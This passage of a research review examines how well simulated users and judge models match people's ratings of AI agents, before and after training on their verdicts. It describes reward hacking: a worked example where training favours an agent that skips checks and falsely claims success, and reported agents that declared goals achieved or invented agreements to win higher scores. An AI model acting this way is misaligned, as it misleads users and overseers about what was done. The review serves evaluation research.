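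| Model size, in billions of parameters | Gemini's ratings: prompted | Gemini's ratings: trained | Real users' ratings: prompted | Real users' ratings: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

A prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.49 on the WildChat test, higher than any of the Gemma models, but it had an unfair advantage because the same model had produced the reference ratings.

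The real users' ratings are the better evidence, and they show an improvement. Training raised the correlation by 0.14 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the middle one, and both gains are statistically significant. The largest model's gain of 0.04 is not significant. Most of the improvement was in document writing, where the smallest model's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.27. None of the gains in maths tutoring was significant, and the largest model's correlation there fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39.

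Larger trained models gave ratings that were closer to Gemini's but no closer to real users'. They may have become better at imitating the way Gemini simulates a user, but this is uncertain because the two tests cover different kinds of conversation.

A correlation of about 0.4 is still low for a reward, since each conversation's own rating has to be right. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.77 for simulators with profiles, which is for averages over groups of conversations. The profile study also kept the same judge and changed the conversations, whereas here every model judged the same ones. The two remedies could probably be combined, but neither study tried this.

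### Training an assistant on the simulator's ratings

Naous and colleagues then used ratings as a reward. The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the simulators were the four-billion-parameter versions. In some runs, the reward was the simulator's own average rating over the conversation. In others, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gave the ratings as an outside judge.

To test the result, the researchers gave each assistant 1,024 tasks from WildBench, a set of real users' requests, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check which requirements each response met.

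| Simulator in training | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator's own ratings | 40.5% |
| Trained on users' messages only | Outside judge | 40.6% |
| Trained with evaluations | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Trained with evaluations | Simulator's own ratings | 41.4% |

All the rewards improved the assistant a lot, and the choice among them made little difference. The simulator trained with evaluations agrees much better with real users than the prompted one of the same size, with a correlation of 0.38 against 0.24. Yet using its ratings as the reward improved the assistant by only 0.9 percentage points more than using the prompted simulator's. The researchers estimated uncertainty by sampling each assistant's answers three times, but they did not repeat the training. Repeating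 it could easily change the order of results this close together.

Gemini wrote the evaluations used to train the best simulator, and it also graded the final assistants, so part of the small advantage may come from matching Gemini's preferences.

No people used or rated the trained assistants, so the study doesn't establish whether users would be more satisfied with them, or whether the simulator began to approve more bad answers as training went on. It shows that the simulator's ratings can replace an outside judge without lowering the checklist score, and that this takes less than half the computation.

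### Sounding human is not the same as judging like a person

In the τ-bench results, simulators that behaved more like people did not tend to judge more like them. Many attempts to improve simulators aim for human-like behaviour, perhaps in the hope that human-like judgement will follow. Zhou and colleagues report four scores for how closely the behaviour of each of twelve general-purpose simulators resembles people's. The average of those four scores has a correlation of −0.55 with agreement on the survey. Most of that correlation comes from Claude 3 Haiku, which behaved least like people and agreed with them best. Without it, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

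Adding the four specialised simulators makes the correlation positive, at about 0.54, because several score poorly on both behaviour and ratings. Their trouble following instructions could worsen both.

Training can make a simulator react to an agent more like people do without improving its survey agreement with them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, trained a model called OSIM-8B on 21.4 million interactions, most of them from human conversations and writing, and then on 23 tasks that involve simulating people. On τ-bench, it scored 93.2 for how it reacted to the agent, close to people's 93.5. An ordinary model of the same size, Qwen3-8B-Instruct, scored 80.3. But OSIM-8B's survey agreement was 70.0, slightly below the ordinary model's 72.2. A version that started from the ordinary model had higher survey agreement, 74.4, but its reaction score was only 83.6.

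Naous and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed parts of the private evaluation. A simulator that wrote only the rating had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's ratings, compared with 0.43 for one that wrote all five parts. But the rating-only simulator's messages were less like real users', with a statistical similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.86. The difference in correlation is small, so the extra parts appear to have made the simulator more realistic without improving its ratings.

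In the shopping study, the simulators that used real conversations responded to the bad assistant much more like people than the prompted simulator did, even though they were just as easy to detect. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones, and on average it gave the simulated ones a 0.4% probability of being human. Even a simple program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

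People are worse than classifiers at telling simulated users from real ones. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents into 109 tasks. A simulated user takes the programmer's place, working from the goals and follow-up requests in the original session. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. In 312 choices, they picked the simulated one 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they may have been doing no better than guessing.

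That result doesn't show whether the simulated user and the programmer would have accepted the same work, because the simulator never gave a satisfaction rating and a separate judge model scored the code. The study also has evidence that the two users differed in what they asked for. By a model's count, which weighted each request by how well it was covered, the simulated users conveyed only 71% to 74% of the original users' requests, depending on the agent. Some of the missing requests may have been unnecessary because the new agent had already done them. But a simulated user that overlooks a requirement could also approve code that the programmer would have sent back, and an annotator looking for signs of a machine might not notice the omission.

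Work on simulators still mostly focuses on how they behave. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* rewards its simulator for passing as human, covering the task and ending the conversation at the right time. Neither the rewards nor the tests involve the simulator's opinion of the assistant.

A more direct approach would be to train a simulator on ratings that users gave to their own conversations. Naous and colleagues trained on ratings written by Gemini, and Meshi and colleagues had users' own reports but trained their simulators only on what the users wrote. Training on users' own ratings might raise agreement further, but probably not close to perfect. If human readers can barely tell from a transcript how satisfied someone was, much of what determines the rating may not be in the transcript.

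## Does agreement change as agents improve?

An agreement score depends on the agent as well as the rater. If a developer measures agreement between a simulator and people while the agent still fails often, the score may be quite different once the agent rarely fails. Part of the change comes from the lower failure rate itself, and happens even if the simulator makes the same kinds of errors as before. But the simulator may also get worse at judging the agent, because a strong agent's failures can be harder to spot.

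### The same rater with a better agent

Suppose a simulator approves 20% of failed tasks and rejects 10% of successful ones, and these two rates never change. Meanwhile the agent improves:

| Tasks that really succeed | 40% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 88% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 8% | 33% | 70% |
| Share of approvals that failed | 25% | 5% | 1% |
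| Approval rate minus success rate, in points | +8 | −4 | −8.5 |

Raw agreement rises because successes become more common, and this simulator judges 90% of successes correctly but only 80% of failures. If the two error rates were swapped, raw agreement would fall from 86% to 80.5% over the same range. The direction of the change therefore shows only whether the simulator has a higher error rate on successes or on failures.

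As agents improve, kappa hardly changes at first and then drops. When nearly all tasks succeed and the simulator approves most of them, the simulator and people would agree 83% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for the weakest agent. Their actual agreement exceeds chance by less than 7 of the remaining 17 percentage points.

As agents improve, the simulator's rejections change more than its approvals. In 1,000 conversations with the weakest agent, the simulator rejects 480 failures and 40 successes. With the strongest agent, it rejects 40 failures and 95 successes, so a developer who reads the rejected conversations to find bugs will mostly find successes. The approvals become more trustworthy. Both changes happen because stronger agents fail less often.

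If these verdicts were used as rewards, a success would still earn 0.7 more than a failure on average, whatever the success rate. Training would still push the agent toward success, but most of the zero rewards would go to conversations in which the agent had succeeded.

To tell whether a simulator has got better or worse, a developer therefore needs its two error rates, measured separately for each agent. Most studies don't report them that way.

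### Twenty-five agents from six companies

Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agents on τ²-bench. They used 13 models by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen, and ran 12 of them at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Mistral Small was the weakest agent and Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, Claude Opus 4.8 as the supervisor ranked the agents almost as the automatic reward did, with the correlation of 0.94 mentioned earlier. When the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4 as the customer, on 114 tasks per agent (apparently only the shop tasks), the correlation was 0.93. At least on those tasks, the ranking doesn't seem to depend on using a Claude model as the customer.

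The comparison is only with the automatic reward. The human annotators rated a separate sample, so nobody knows how people would have ranked the 25 agents.

The supervisor's counts for all the agents together show that it approved about 20% of the failures and rejected about 47% of the successes, if a score of at least 5 out of 7 counts as approval. At those rates, if an agent succeeded 95% of the time, more than nine in ten of the supervisor's rejections would be wrong. A lower cutoff would reduce that share, but the supervisor would approve more failures.

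### Choosing between two similar agents

Developers more often compare two fairly good versions than a poor agent with a good one. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore counted how often, across all pairs of agents, the supervisor gave the higher average score to the agent with the lower success rate. Picking at random would do this for 50% of pairs. The supervisor did it for 2 of the 211 pairs (0.9%) whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, but for 27 of the 87 closer pairs (31%).

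The 95% interval for the 31% is wide, from 11.6% to 50%, because the 87 pairs come from only 13 models. The judge is clearly less reliable on close pairs, with an error rate of 45% among pairs less than 5 points apart, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Close pairs are more common among good agents, making up 55% of the pairs in the top half of the ranking compared with about 30% of all pairs. As agents approach the maximum score, they have less room to differ, so the judge's weakness on close pairs matters more.

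The 31% error rate is a fair measure of how often the judge's ranking departs from the reward, but a poor estimate of how often a developer would release the worse agent. Each agent's success rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so a gap of less than 10 points can easily be luck, and the agent with the lower rate may really be the better one. But luck doesn't fully explain the judge's errors, because the judge scored the same conversations that the researchers used to calculate the success rates. A judge that recognised every success would have reproduced the agents' order exactly, even if that order was due to luck.

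Adding more judges didn't help. The average score of four models, two from the Claude family and two from GPT, also put 27 of the 87 pairs in the wrong order. Bodhwani and colleagues tried 21 signals in all, and none did better than the best single judge. They attribute this to the models tending to make mistakes on the same pairs. That seems only partly right, because they also report 60 close pairs that at least one of five signals got wrong, and all five were wrong on only 4 of them. Those five signals included the shopper rating and a pooled score, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

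When the researchers let the judge skip pairs whose scores differed by no more than chance would explain, its error rate on the rest fell to 14.8%. But it then ranked at most half of the close pairs, so a developer would need another way to decide the others.

Twelve of the close pairs were the same model at two temperatures. These pairs are the most like two versions of one agent, and the supervisor got 3 of the 12 wrong. But changing the temperature is much simpler than a round of training, and 12 pairs are far too few to give a reliable error rate.

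A test with real customers suggests that simulated users can recognise a small improvement but misjudge its size. *UserArena* (2026) compared two ways of ranking products in an online shop that had already tried both on its customers. All eight simulators agreed with the customers about which ranking drew more clicks. The difference in clicks between the rankings in simulation ranged from 0.4% of the real difference (Qwen3.5-2B) to more than twice as large (GPT-6-Luna). The test covered only one pair of rankings and measured clicks rather than verdicts on a finished task.

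### Satisfaction and success across agents

Bodhwani and colleagues also compared the model's ratings as a shopper with the agents' success rates. They converted each agent's average rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted its success rate, to see how far satisfaction overstated success. Some of the agents, at one temperature each:

| Agent | Success rate | Shopper rating, 1 to 7 | Overstatement |
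|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 2.71 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 3.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 5.60 | +0.40 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54% | 5.63 | +0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 5.85 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 5.79 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 5.97 | −0.04 |

The overstatement was between 0.20 and 0.40 for all the Mistral and Qwen agents, and close to zero for the strongest agents from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not necessarily mean that the simulated shopper judges good agents more accurately.

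The ratings don't support that. GPT-5.5 succeeded more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B, yet its shopper rating was only 0.19 points higher. The overstatement disappeared because the success rate rose to match a rating that was already high. A rater that gave every conversation 5.7 would overstate Qwen3-32B's success by 0.41 and understate GPT-5.5's by 0.06, which is almost the pattern in the table. The simulator in the arithmetic example also went from overstating success to understating it, even though its error rates stayed the same.

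An overstatement of zero has no special meaning here, because a satisfaction score of 5.8 out of 7 and a success rate of 80% are different quantities that happen to fall at the same point on the scale. The study doesn't report the share of each agent's failures that the shopper approved, so we can't tell whether the shopper's judgement improved.

Agents with nearly the same success rate also got very different ratings. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B both completed a little over a third of their tasks, but their ratings were almost three points apart. Most of that gap must come from something other than success, probably how the agents write.

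Even so, the shopper's average ratings put the 25 agents in roughly the right order. The published averages have a rank correlation of about 0.84 with success, mainly because the Llama agents and the smaller Mistral ones got low ratings. This is surprising, because the same ratings were no better than chance at telling which individual conversations had succeeded (an AUC of 0.49). If better agents get higher ratings, successes should get somewhat higher ratings too, because more of them come from better agents. Something must cancel this out, and the most likely explanation is that within one agent's conversations the successes got slightly lower ratings than the failures. Correct refusals could cause this.

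The shopper rating could therefore rank 25 agents fairly well but still fail as a training reward, which must separate one agent's good conversations from its bad ones.

### Preference for the judge's own family

Bodhwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and that the difference was 0.75 points larger on the seven-point scale when the agent was also a Claude model. With an older pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the increase was similar, at 0.67 points.

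A bonus of 0.75 points is large compared with the differences between good agents. Among the nine agents with the highest success rates, the study's average supervisor scores range from 4.78 to 5.62, a difference of 0.84 points. Those averages are apparently not Claude Opus 4.8's own, but if its scores are spread about as widely, the bonus could move an agent from near the bottom of this group to near the top, or over a fixed threshold for release.

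The researchers interpret the margin as the Claude judge favouring its own family, but a difference between two judges can't show which of them is biased. GPT-5.5 may instead be underrating Claude agents, since it ranked the two Claude Opus 4.6 agents eighth and ninth although they had the two highest success rates. Both judges put the three GPT agents first, so the Claude judge didn't just rank Claude agents at the top. The margin could also arise because the Claude agents were all fairly strong, while the other group included every weak agent. If Claude Opus 4.8 gives higher scores than GPT-5.5 mainly to good work, the same margin would appear without any family preference. Comparing the Claude agents with only the DeepSeek and GPT agents would be a better test.

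A constant bonus would cancel out when a developer compares successive versions of one agent. The bonus matters when the comparison includes agents from different families, or when the agent has to reach a fixed score.

### Stronger agents' failures are harder to spot

Results from the 25 agents show how a judge ranks different models at one time, but not whether its false-approval rate rises as agents improve. The best evidence on that uses people's labels and judge models rather than simulated users. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 real websites, such as finding a product that meets certain conditions. At least two people labelled every run as a success or a failure from the actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. A judge model then assessed the same runs from selected screenshots and the list of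 actions.

Two of the agents were successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. The study reports success rates and agreement, from which the error rates can be calculated. With the older version, for example, people and the GPT-4o judge disagreed on 13.7% of runs, and the judge approved 6.8 points more runs than people did. So about 10.3% of all runs were false approvals and 3.4% were false rejections. Dividing the 10.3% by the 71% of runs that failed gives a false-approval rate of 14%.

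| Agent | Success, according to people | Agreement, GPT-4o judge | False-approval rate, GPT-4o judge | Agreement, o4-mini judge | False-approval rate, o4-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29% | 86% | 14% | 87% | 6% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56% | 79% | 28% | 82% | 10% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61% | 82% | 37% | 84% | 17% |

The GPT-4o judge's false-approval rate doubled from one Claude version to the next, and its agreement with people fell from about 87% to 79%. A change in the base rate doesn't explain the fall, because agreement would have stayed at about 87% if the judge had kept its earlier error rates. The increase in false approvals is also unlikely to be due to chance. For the o4-mini judge, the increase between the two Claude versions could be due to chance, but the increase from Claude 3.5 to Operator probably isn't.

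The other three agents succeeded about 30% of the time, like the older Claude version, and their false-approval rates were also low, at 14% to 21% with GPT-4o as the judge and 5% to 10% with o4-mini. The o4-mini judge rejected 31% of the older Claude version's successful runs, compared with 24% for the newer Claude version and 16% for Operator, the stronger agents. It seems to have been more likely to approve the stronger agents' runs, whether they succeeded or failed.

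The kind of mistake may partly explain this. Operator made 58% of its errors in filtering or sorting, such as applying the wrong price range. After such an error, the agent still reaches a page of plausible results, so a judge has to check the details to notice the problem. The weaker agents more often ignored requirements or repeated the same action.

The failures that remain might also be harder to judge because they come from harder tasks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by having 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The checkers missed more errors when a stronger model had written the solution. The difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect on how many errors they caught, but it did make them less likely to recognise correct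 solutions. A fluent, almost correct answer could mislead a simulated customer in the same way, although a customer-service conversation is very different from a maths problem.

Another possible reason is that models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 130 models and found that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If the agent and the judge misread a rule in the same way, the judge will approve the result.

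*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* seems to show an even larger effect, but much of it may be an artefact. The study compared the judges from three web benchmarks with a more careful model-based verifier. On tasks from the benchmark that Xue and colleagues built, the benchmark's judge approved 23% of the failures of a small agent, Fara-7B, and 49% of the failures of an agent based on GPT-5. But these failures were identified by the verifier's labels, and in a test against people the verifier had rejected 31% of the runs that people judged successes and approved 8% of those they judged failures.

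If those rates hold for both agents, about 5% of the Fara-7B runs that the verifier marked as failures were really successes, compared with about 40% for GPT-5, because GPT-5 had many more successes for the verifier to reject by mistake. A benchmark judge that correctly approved these runs would appear to make far more false approvals with GPT-5. These apparent errors could account for more than half of the increase. An imperfect reference becomes less useful as agents improve, for the same reason as the simulator's rejections in the arithmetic example.

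### People's judgements across model generations

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes without knowing who had written them. The changes came from several generations of models (GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5). All the changes in the main analysis had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that their projects had once accepted, which was about a third of the time. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

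The gap grew by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, it grew by only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR rightly treats this as weak evidence. The gap could also grow without the tests becoming less reliable. If maintainers always rejected half of the changes that passed, the gap would be 20 points for a model that passed 40% of the tests and 40 points for one that passed 80%.

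The maintainers' reasons for rejecting a change did shift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Many cases moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, which the tests were never meant to catch. Something similar could happen with a simulated customer that has a fixed list of requirements, if the agent learns to meet the list but still has faults that the list doesn't cover.

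In both of these human studies, people reviewed work on a task someone else had set. In the shopping study by Meshi and colleagues, the users gave their own ratings, and the judge model gave the good assistant higher satisfaction and lower frustration scores than the users did. The pattern among the 25 agents was the opposite, with satisfaction overstating success most for weak agents. The two results are compatible because the shopping study compares a model's ratings with users' own ratings, while the 25-agent result compares them with task success. As an agent improves, a simulator's ratings can therefore move closer to the success rate but further from users' own opinions.

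None of these studies had people rate successive checkpoints of one agent as it learned. The closest comparison is between two generations of a commercial model, but they differ in many ways, and neither learned from the verdicts of the judge that assessed it. The web agents and most of the coding models are from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger agents and judges now exist. The finding that better agents' failures are harder to spot probably still holds when the judge stays the same, but a developer who upgrades the judge along with the agent might see no increase in false approvals.

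## Does agreement measured before training hold afterwards?

Agreement measured before training may not hold afterwards, because an agent trained on a simulator's verdicts can learn to fail in ways the simulator doesn't detect. The trained agent may no longer produce the kind of conversations on which the developer compared the simulator with people.

The most useful evidence comes from two studies that collected people's opinions of both trained and untrained agents. In both studies, the training scores came from judge models rather than simulated users. These scores rose a lot, while people saw a smaller improvement or none. But people mostly agreed with the judge models about which trained agent was best.

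### How training can raise the false-approval rate

Suppose an agent can handle a customer's request in two ways. In manner A, it checks its work and tells the customer when something has gone wrong. In manner B, it skips the check and confidently says that everything is done.

| | Manner A | Manner B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that really succeed | 70% | 50% |
| Successes that the simulator approves | 90% | 95% |
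| Failures that the simulator approves | 20% | 70% |
| All conversations that it approves | 69% | 82.5% |
| Share of approvals that failed | 9% | 42% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 87% | 62.5% |

Manner B earns the higher average reward, 0.825 against 0.69, even though it succeeds less often. Training therefore moves the policy to B, and the false-approval rate rises from 20% to 70%. The simulator would still give the same verdict on any given conversation, but it now gets different conversations.

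The lower success rate explains very little of the fall in accuracy. With manner A's error rates, a drop in success from 70% to 50% would have lowered the share of correct verdicts only from 87% to 85%.

The same result follows from the way training adjusts the policy. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent uses manner B, and suppose that training controls it through a parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average reward then changes at the rate

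$$\frac{d\bar{r}}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.825 - 0.69)$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training keeps making manner B more common. The true success rate changes at $p(1-p)(0.5-0.7)$, which is always negative, but training never uses it. An agent that rarely uses manner B changes slowly at first and then much faster, because $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is close to 0.

A test before training could easily miss the problem. Suppose the untrained agent uses manner B in one conversation out of ten, and the developer has people check 100 conversations. The agent fails in about 32 of them, and the simulator approves about 9 of those failures, a false-approval rate of 28%. Only about 5 of the failures involve manner B, too few to show that the simulator approves most manner B failures. If training then raises manner B's share of conversations to 90%, the false-approval rate rises to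 67%.

Training on imperfect verdicts can still improve the agent. With the other figures unchanged, manner B receives more reward than manner A only if the simulator approves more than 43% of B's failures. Below that point, training favours A and the agent improves. A developer therefore needs to know how much the simulator's error rates vary across the behaviours the agent could learn, which an average over its current behaviour doesn't show.

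Real agents can also vary their behaviour in far more than two ways. Even if a simulator overrates some behaviours and underrates others equally often, training selects for high scores, so the behaviours it keeps will tend to be overrated. Researchers call this over-optimisation when the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or started to fall.

### GPT-4's scores before training

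The clearest before-and-after case uses models that are long out of date. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had language models and people play characters with private goals. One character might want to sell a car for at least $3,400 while the other wants to pay less. Neither character is a user the other has to serve, and GPT-4, the judge model, scored both.

GPT-4 rated each character on seven dimensions, including believability, keeping secrets and goal completion (scored from 0 to 10). To test these ratings, the researchers had several people rate each character in 200 conversations, without telling them which characters a model had played. They averaged the people's scores and correlated the averages with GPT-4's scores.

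For characters played by models, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's was highest on goal completion, at 0.71. It was 0.62 for financial benefits, 0.56 for the effect on the relationship and only 0.22 for keeping secrets. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score. *SOTOPIA* concludes that GPT-4 can stand in for people on some dimensions, "with some caution".

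This was a reasonable conclusion about the agents in the study, which were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and MPT. None of them had learned from GPT-4's scores in this environment.

### GPT-4's scores after training

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) then trained agents on the goal score, partly because it had agreed best with people. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in two ways. In the first, it imitated conversations between GPT-4 agents, mainly those with high goal scores. In the second, which they call self-reinforcement, it learned from the 20% of its own conversations on each task that had the highest goal scores. The best agent was trained by imitation and then by self-reinforcement.

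Neither method keeps collecting new conversations as the agent changes, but both make highly scored behaviour more common, so they should create the same problem, perhaps in a milder form.

For the comparison with people, each agent held 28 conversations with GPT-3.5, covering 14 hard scenarios. The goal scores were:

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
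| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, without this training | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Training raised the agent's score by 2.46 points when GPT-4 rated it and by 1.40 points, a little over half as much, when people did. The best trained agent scored 0.18 points below the GPT-4 agent in GPT-4's ratings and 0.96 points below it in people's ratings.

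On the full set of 90 scenarios, GPT-4 gave the trained agent and the GPT-4 agent the same goal score, 7.62. The researchers had no human ratings for that set because of the cost. Anyone who relied on those scores would have concluded that the trained agent, a small model, had matched GPT-4.

How much GPT-4 overrated a conversation depended on how the agent behaved, so the error could affect training in a way that overrating every conversation equally would not. The correlations in the last column don't show this, because a general rise in the scores doesn't change them. *SOTOPIA-π* describes the correlations as high for all the agents, including the best trained one, even though GPT-4 overrated that agent by 1.42 points.

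### Did training on the score cause the gap?

The other six dimensions offer some evidence that it did. The difference between GPT-4's scores and people's grew on goal completion, which the researchers used for training, but shrank on several others. On believability, GPT-4 overrated the untrained agent by 3.00 points and the best trained one by 1.91. On following social rules, the difference fell from 1.11 to 0.28. Averaged over all seven dimensions, it hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.85, so GPT-4 didn't simply overrate the trained agent more in general. The one exception is gaining knowledge, where the difference grew from 1.52 to 2.34 even though the training didn't select for it.

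Most of the gap on goal completion came from imitating GPT-4, which raised it from 0.36 to 1.27. Self-reinforcement added only 0.15 after imitation, and 0.28 without it. The small model may have picked up GPT-4's way of talking more easily than its ability to achieve goals, and GPT-4 may have rated that style highly. If so, selecting for high scores explains less of the gap than it first seems to.

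People's ratings of the agent's conversation partner suggest another explanation. When the GPT-4 agent talked to GPT-3.5, people gave the agent 5.25 for goal completion and its partner 3.64. They gave the best trained agent 4.29 and its partner 5.55. The trained agent seems to have reached agreements that suited its partner better than itself. GPT-4 would overrate such an agent if it counted a friendly agreement as success even on poor terms, much as a simulated customer might approve a pleasant conversation that ends without the refund. The study didn't test this explanation.

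These figures are all uncertain because each agent had only 28 rated conversations. Even the improvement people saw over the untrained agent just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The fall in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58 could easily be due to chance, and the correlation was higher for the agent trained with self-reinforcement alone than for the untrained agent. The growing difference in average scores is the stronger finding, although the researchers' significance tests compare the scores people gave the agents, not the size of this difference.

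The researchers also replaced about 20% of the human ratings because two annotators disagreed strongly. This probably made the human scores less noisy and raised their correlation with GPT-4's above what unfiltered ratings would have shown.

### Later agents and the original validation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, also trained agents for SOTOPIA's scenarios and used GPT-4o to evaluate them. They justify this by its agreement with people in the original 2023 study. They also cite *SOTOPIA-π* as a precedent, although that study had found that the gap between the model's ratings and people's grew with training.

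Their best agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.71 points higher than GPT-4o for goal completion (7.68 against 6.97) when both talked to GPT-4o on the hard scenarios. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4 overrated the best trained agent by 0.78 points more than it overrated the GPT-4 agent. An error of that size here would erase the lead. The error may well be smaller, because GPT-4o is a different judge and did not supply the rewards, but the human evaluation left out the comparison with GPT-4o, so it cannot confirm this.

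Wang, Li and colleagues took two precautions against over-optimisation. They used a different model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge the agent's progress during training, so the agent could not adapt directly to GPT-4o's mistakes. They also added a penalty for length, because in early experiments the agent wrote longer answers without improving its strategy. Without the penalty, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1,617 tokens per turn instead of 647, and GPT-4o gave it a slightly lower goal score.

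The researchers also listed ways agents had tried to get undeserved high scores. Some agents wrote that their goal was fully achieved, called the conversation perfect or summarised an agreement the two sides had never reached. The researchers found no such cases in the final agent's conversations. A simulated customer could be misled by the same claims, especially if it can't see the agent's tool calls.

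Three annotators then compared the final agent with three other trained agents, without knowing which was which. They preferred it on goal completion, relationships and material benefits. This agrees with GPT-4o's goal scores, so the judge's ranking still held after training. But the annotators compared only trained agents, so GPT-4o could have overrated all of them by a similar amount and still ranked them correctly. The annotators also picked a winner in each pair rather than labelling each conversation a success or failure, so the judge's error rates are unknown.

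The original *SOTOPIA-π* scores show a similar pattern. GPT-4 and people ranked the three trained agents in the same order, with the agent trained by imitation and then self-reinforcement first, the one trained only by imitation second, and the one trained only by self-reinforcement last. They disagreed mainly about how the trained agents compared with models that had not had this training. For example, GPT-4 rated the imitation-only agent above GPT-3.5 (4.82 against 4.21), while people rated it below (3.55 against 4.08).

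### A higher reward that people did not notice

The two characters in SOTOPIA are equals. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied the more usual case of an assistant that learns from conversations with simulated users. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different simulators and asked people to choose between the trained assistants.

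All four simulators were based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The plain role-player had only a prompt to act like a user with a certain goal. A second role-player began each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth simulator on real users' messages to ChatGPT.

Two judge models scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The judges were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out. The simulator affected the reward only through what it wrote, so this study is more about a simulator's conversations than its verdicts. Naous and colleagues used a simulator's own ratings as the reward, but did not have people rate the resulting assistants.

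With the plain role-player, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 on a scale converted to 100. To test whether this improvement depended on the simulator, Suh and colleagues had every assistant talk to all four simulators and to a fifth that was not used in training. They had fine-tuned the fifth on newer conversations, most of them with later ChatGPT models.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the plain role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
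|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with a real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| The same with a persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on newer conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulators are easier to talk to than others. The two trained assistants have nearly the same score in the top row, but with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with the plain role-player is almost 10 points behind. A developer who tested both assistants only with the role-player would have missed this difference.

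People did find a difference. The researchers recruited 283 participants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. The participants saw both assistants' answers side by side for at least five turns, chose the better one each time and continued the conversation from there. At least 90 people compared each pair:

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first | 95% interval |
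|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

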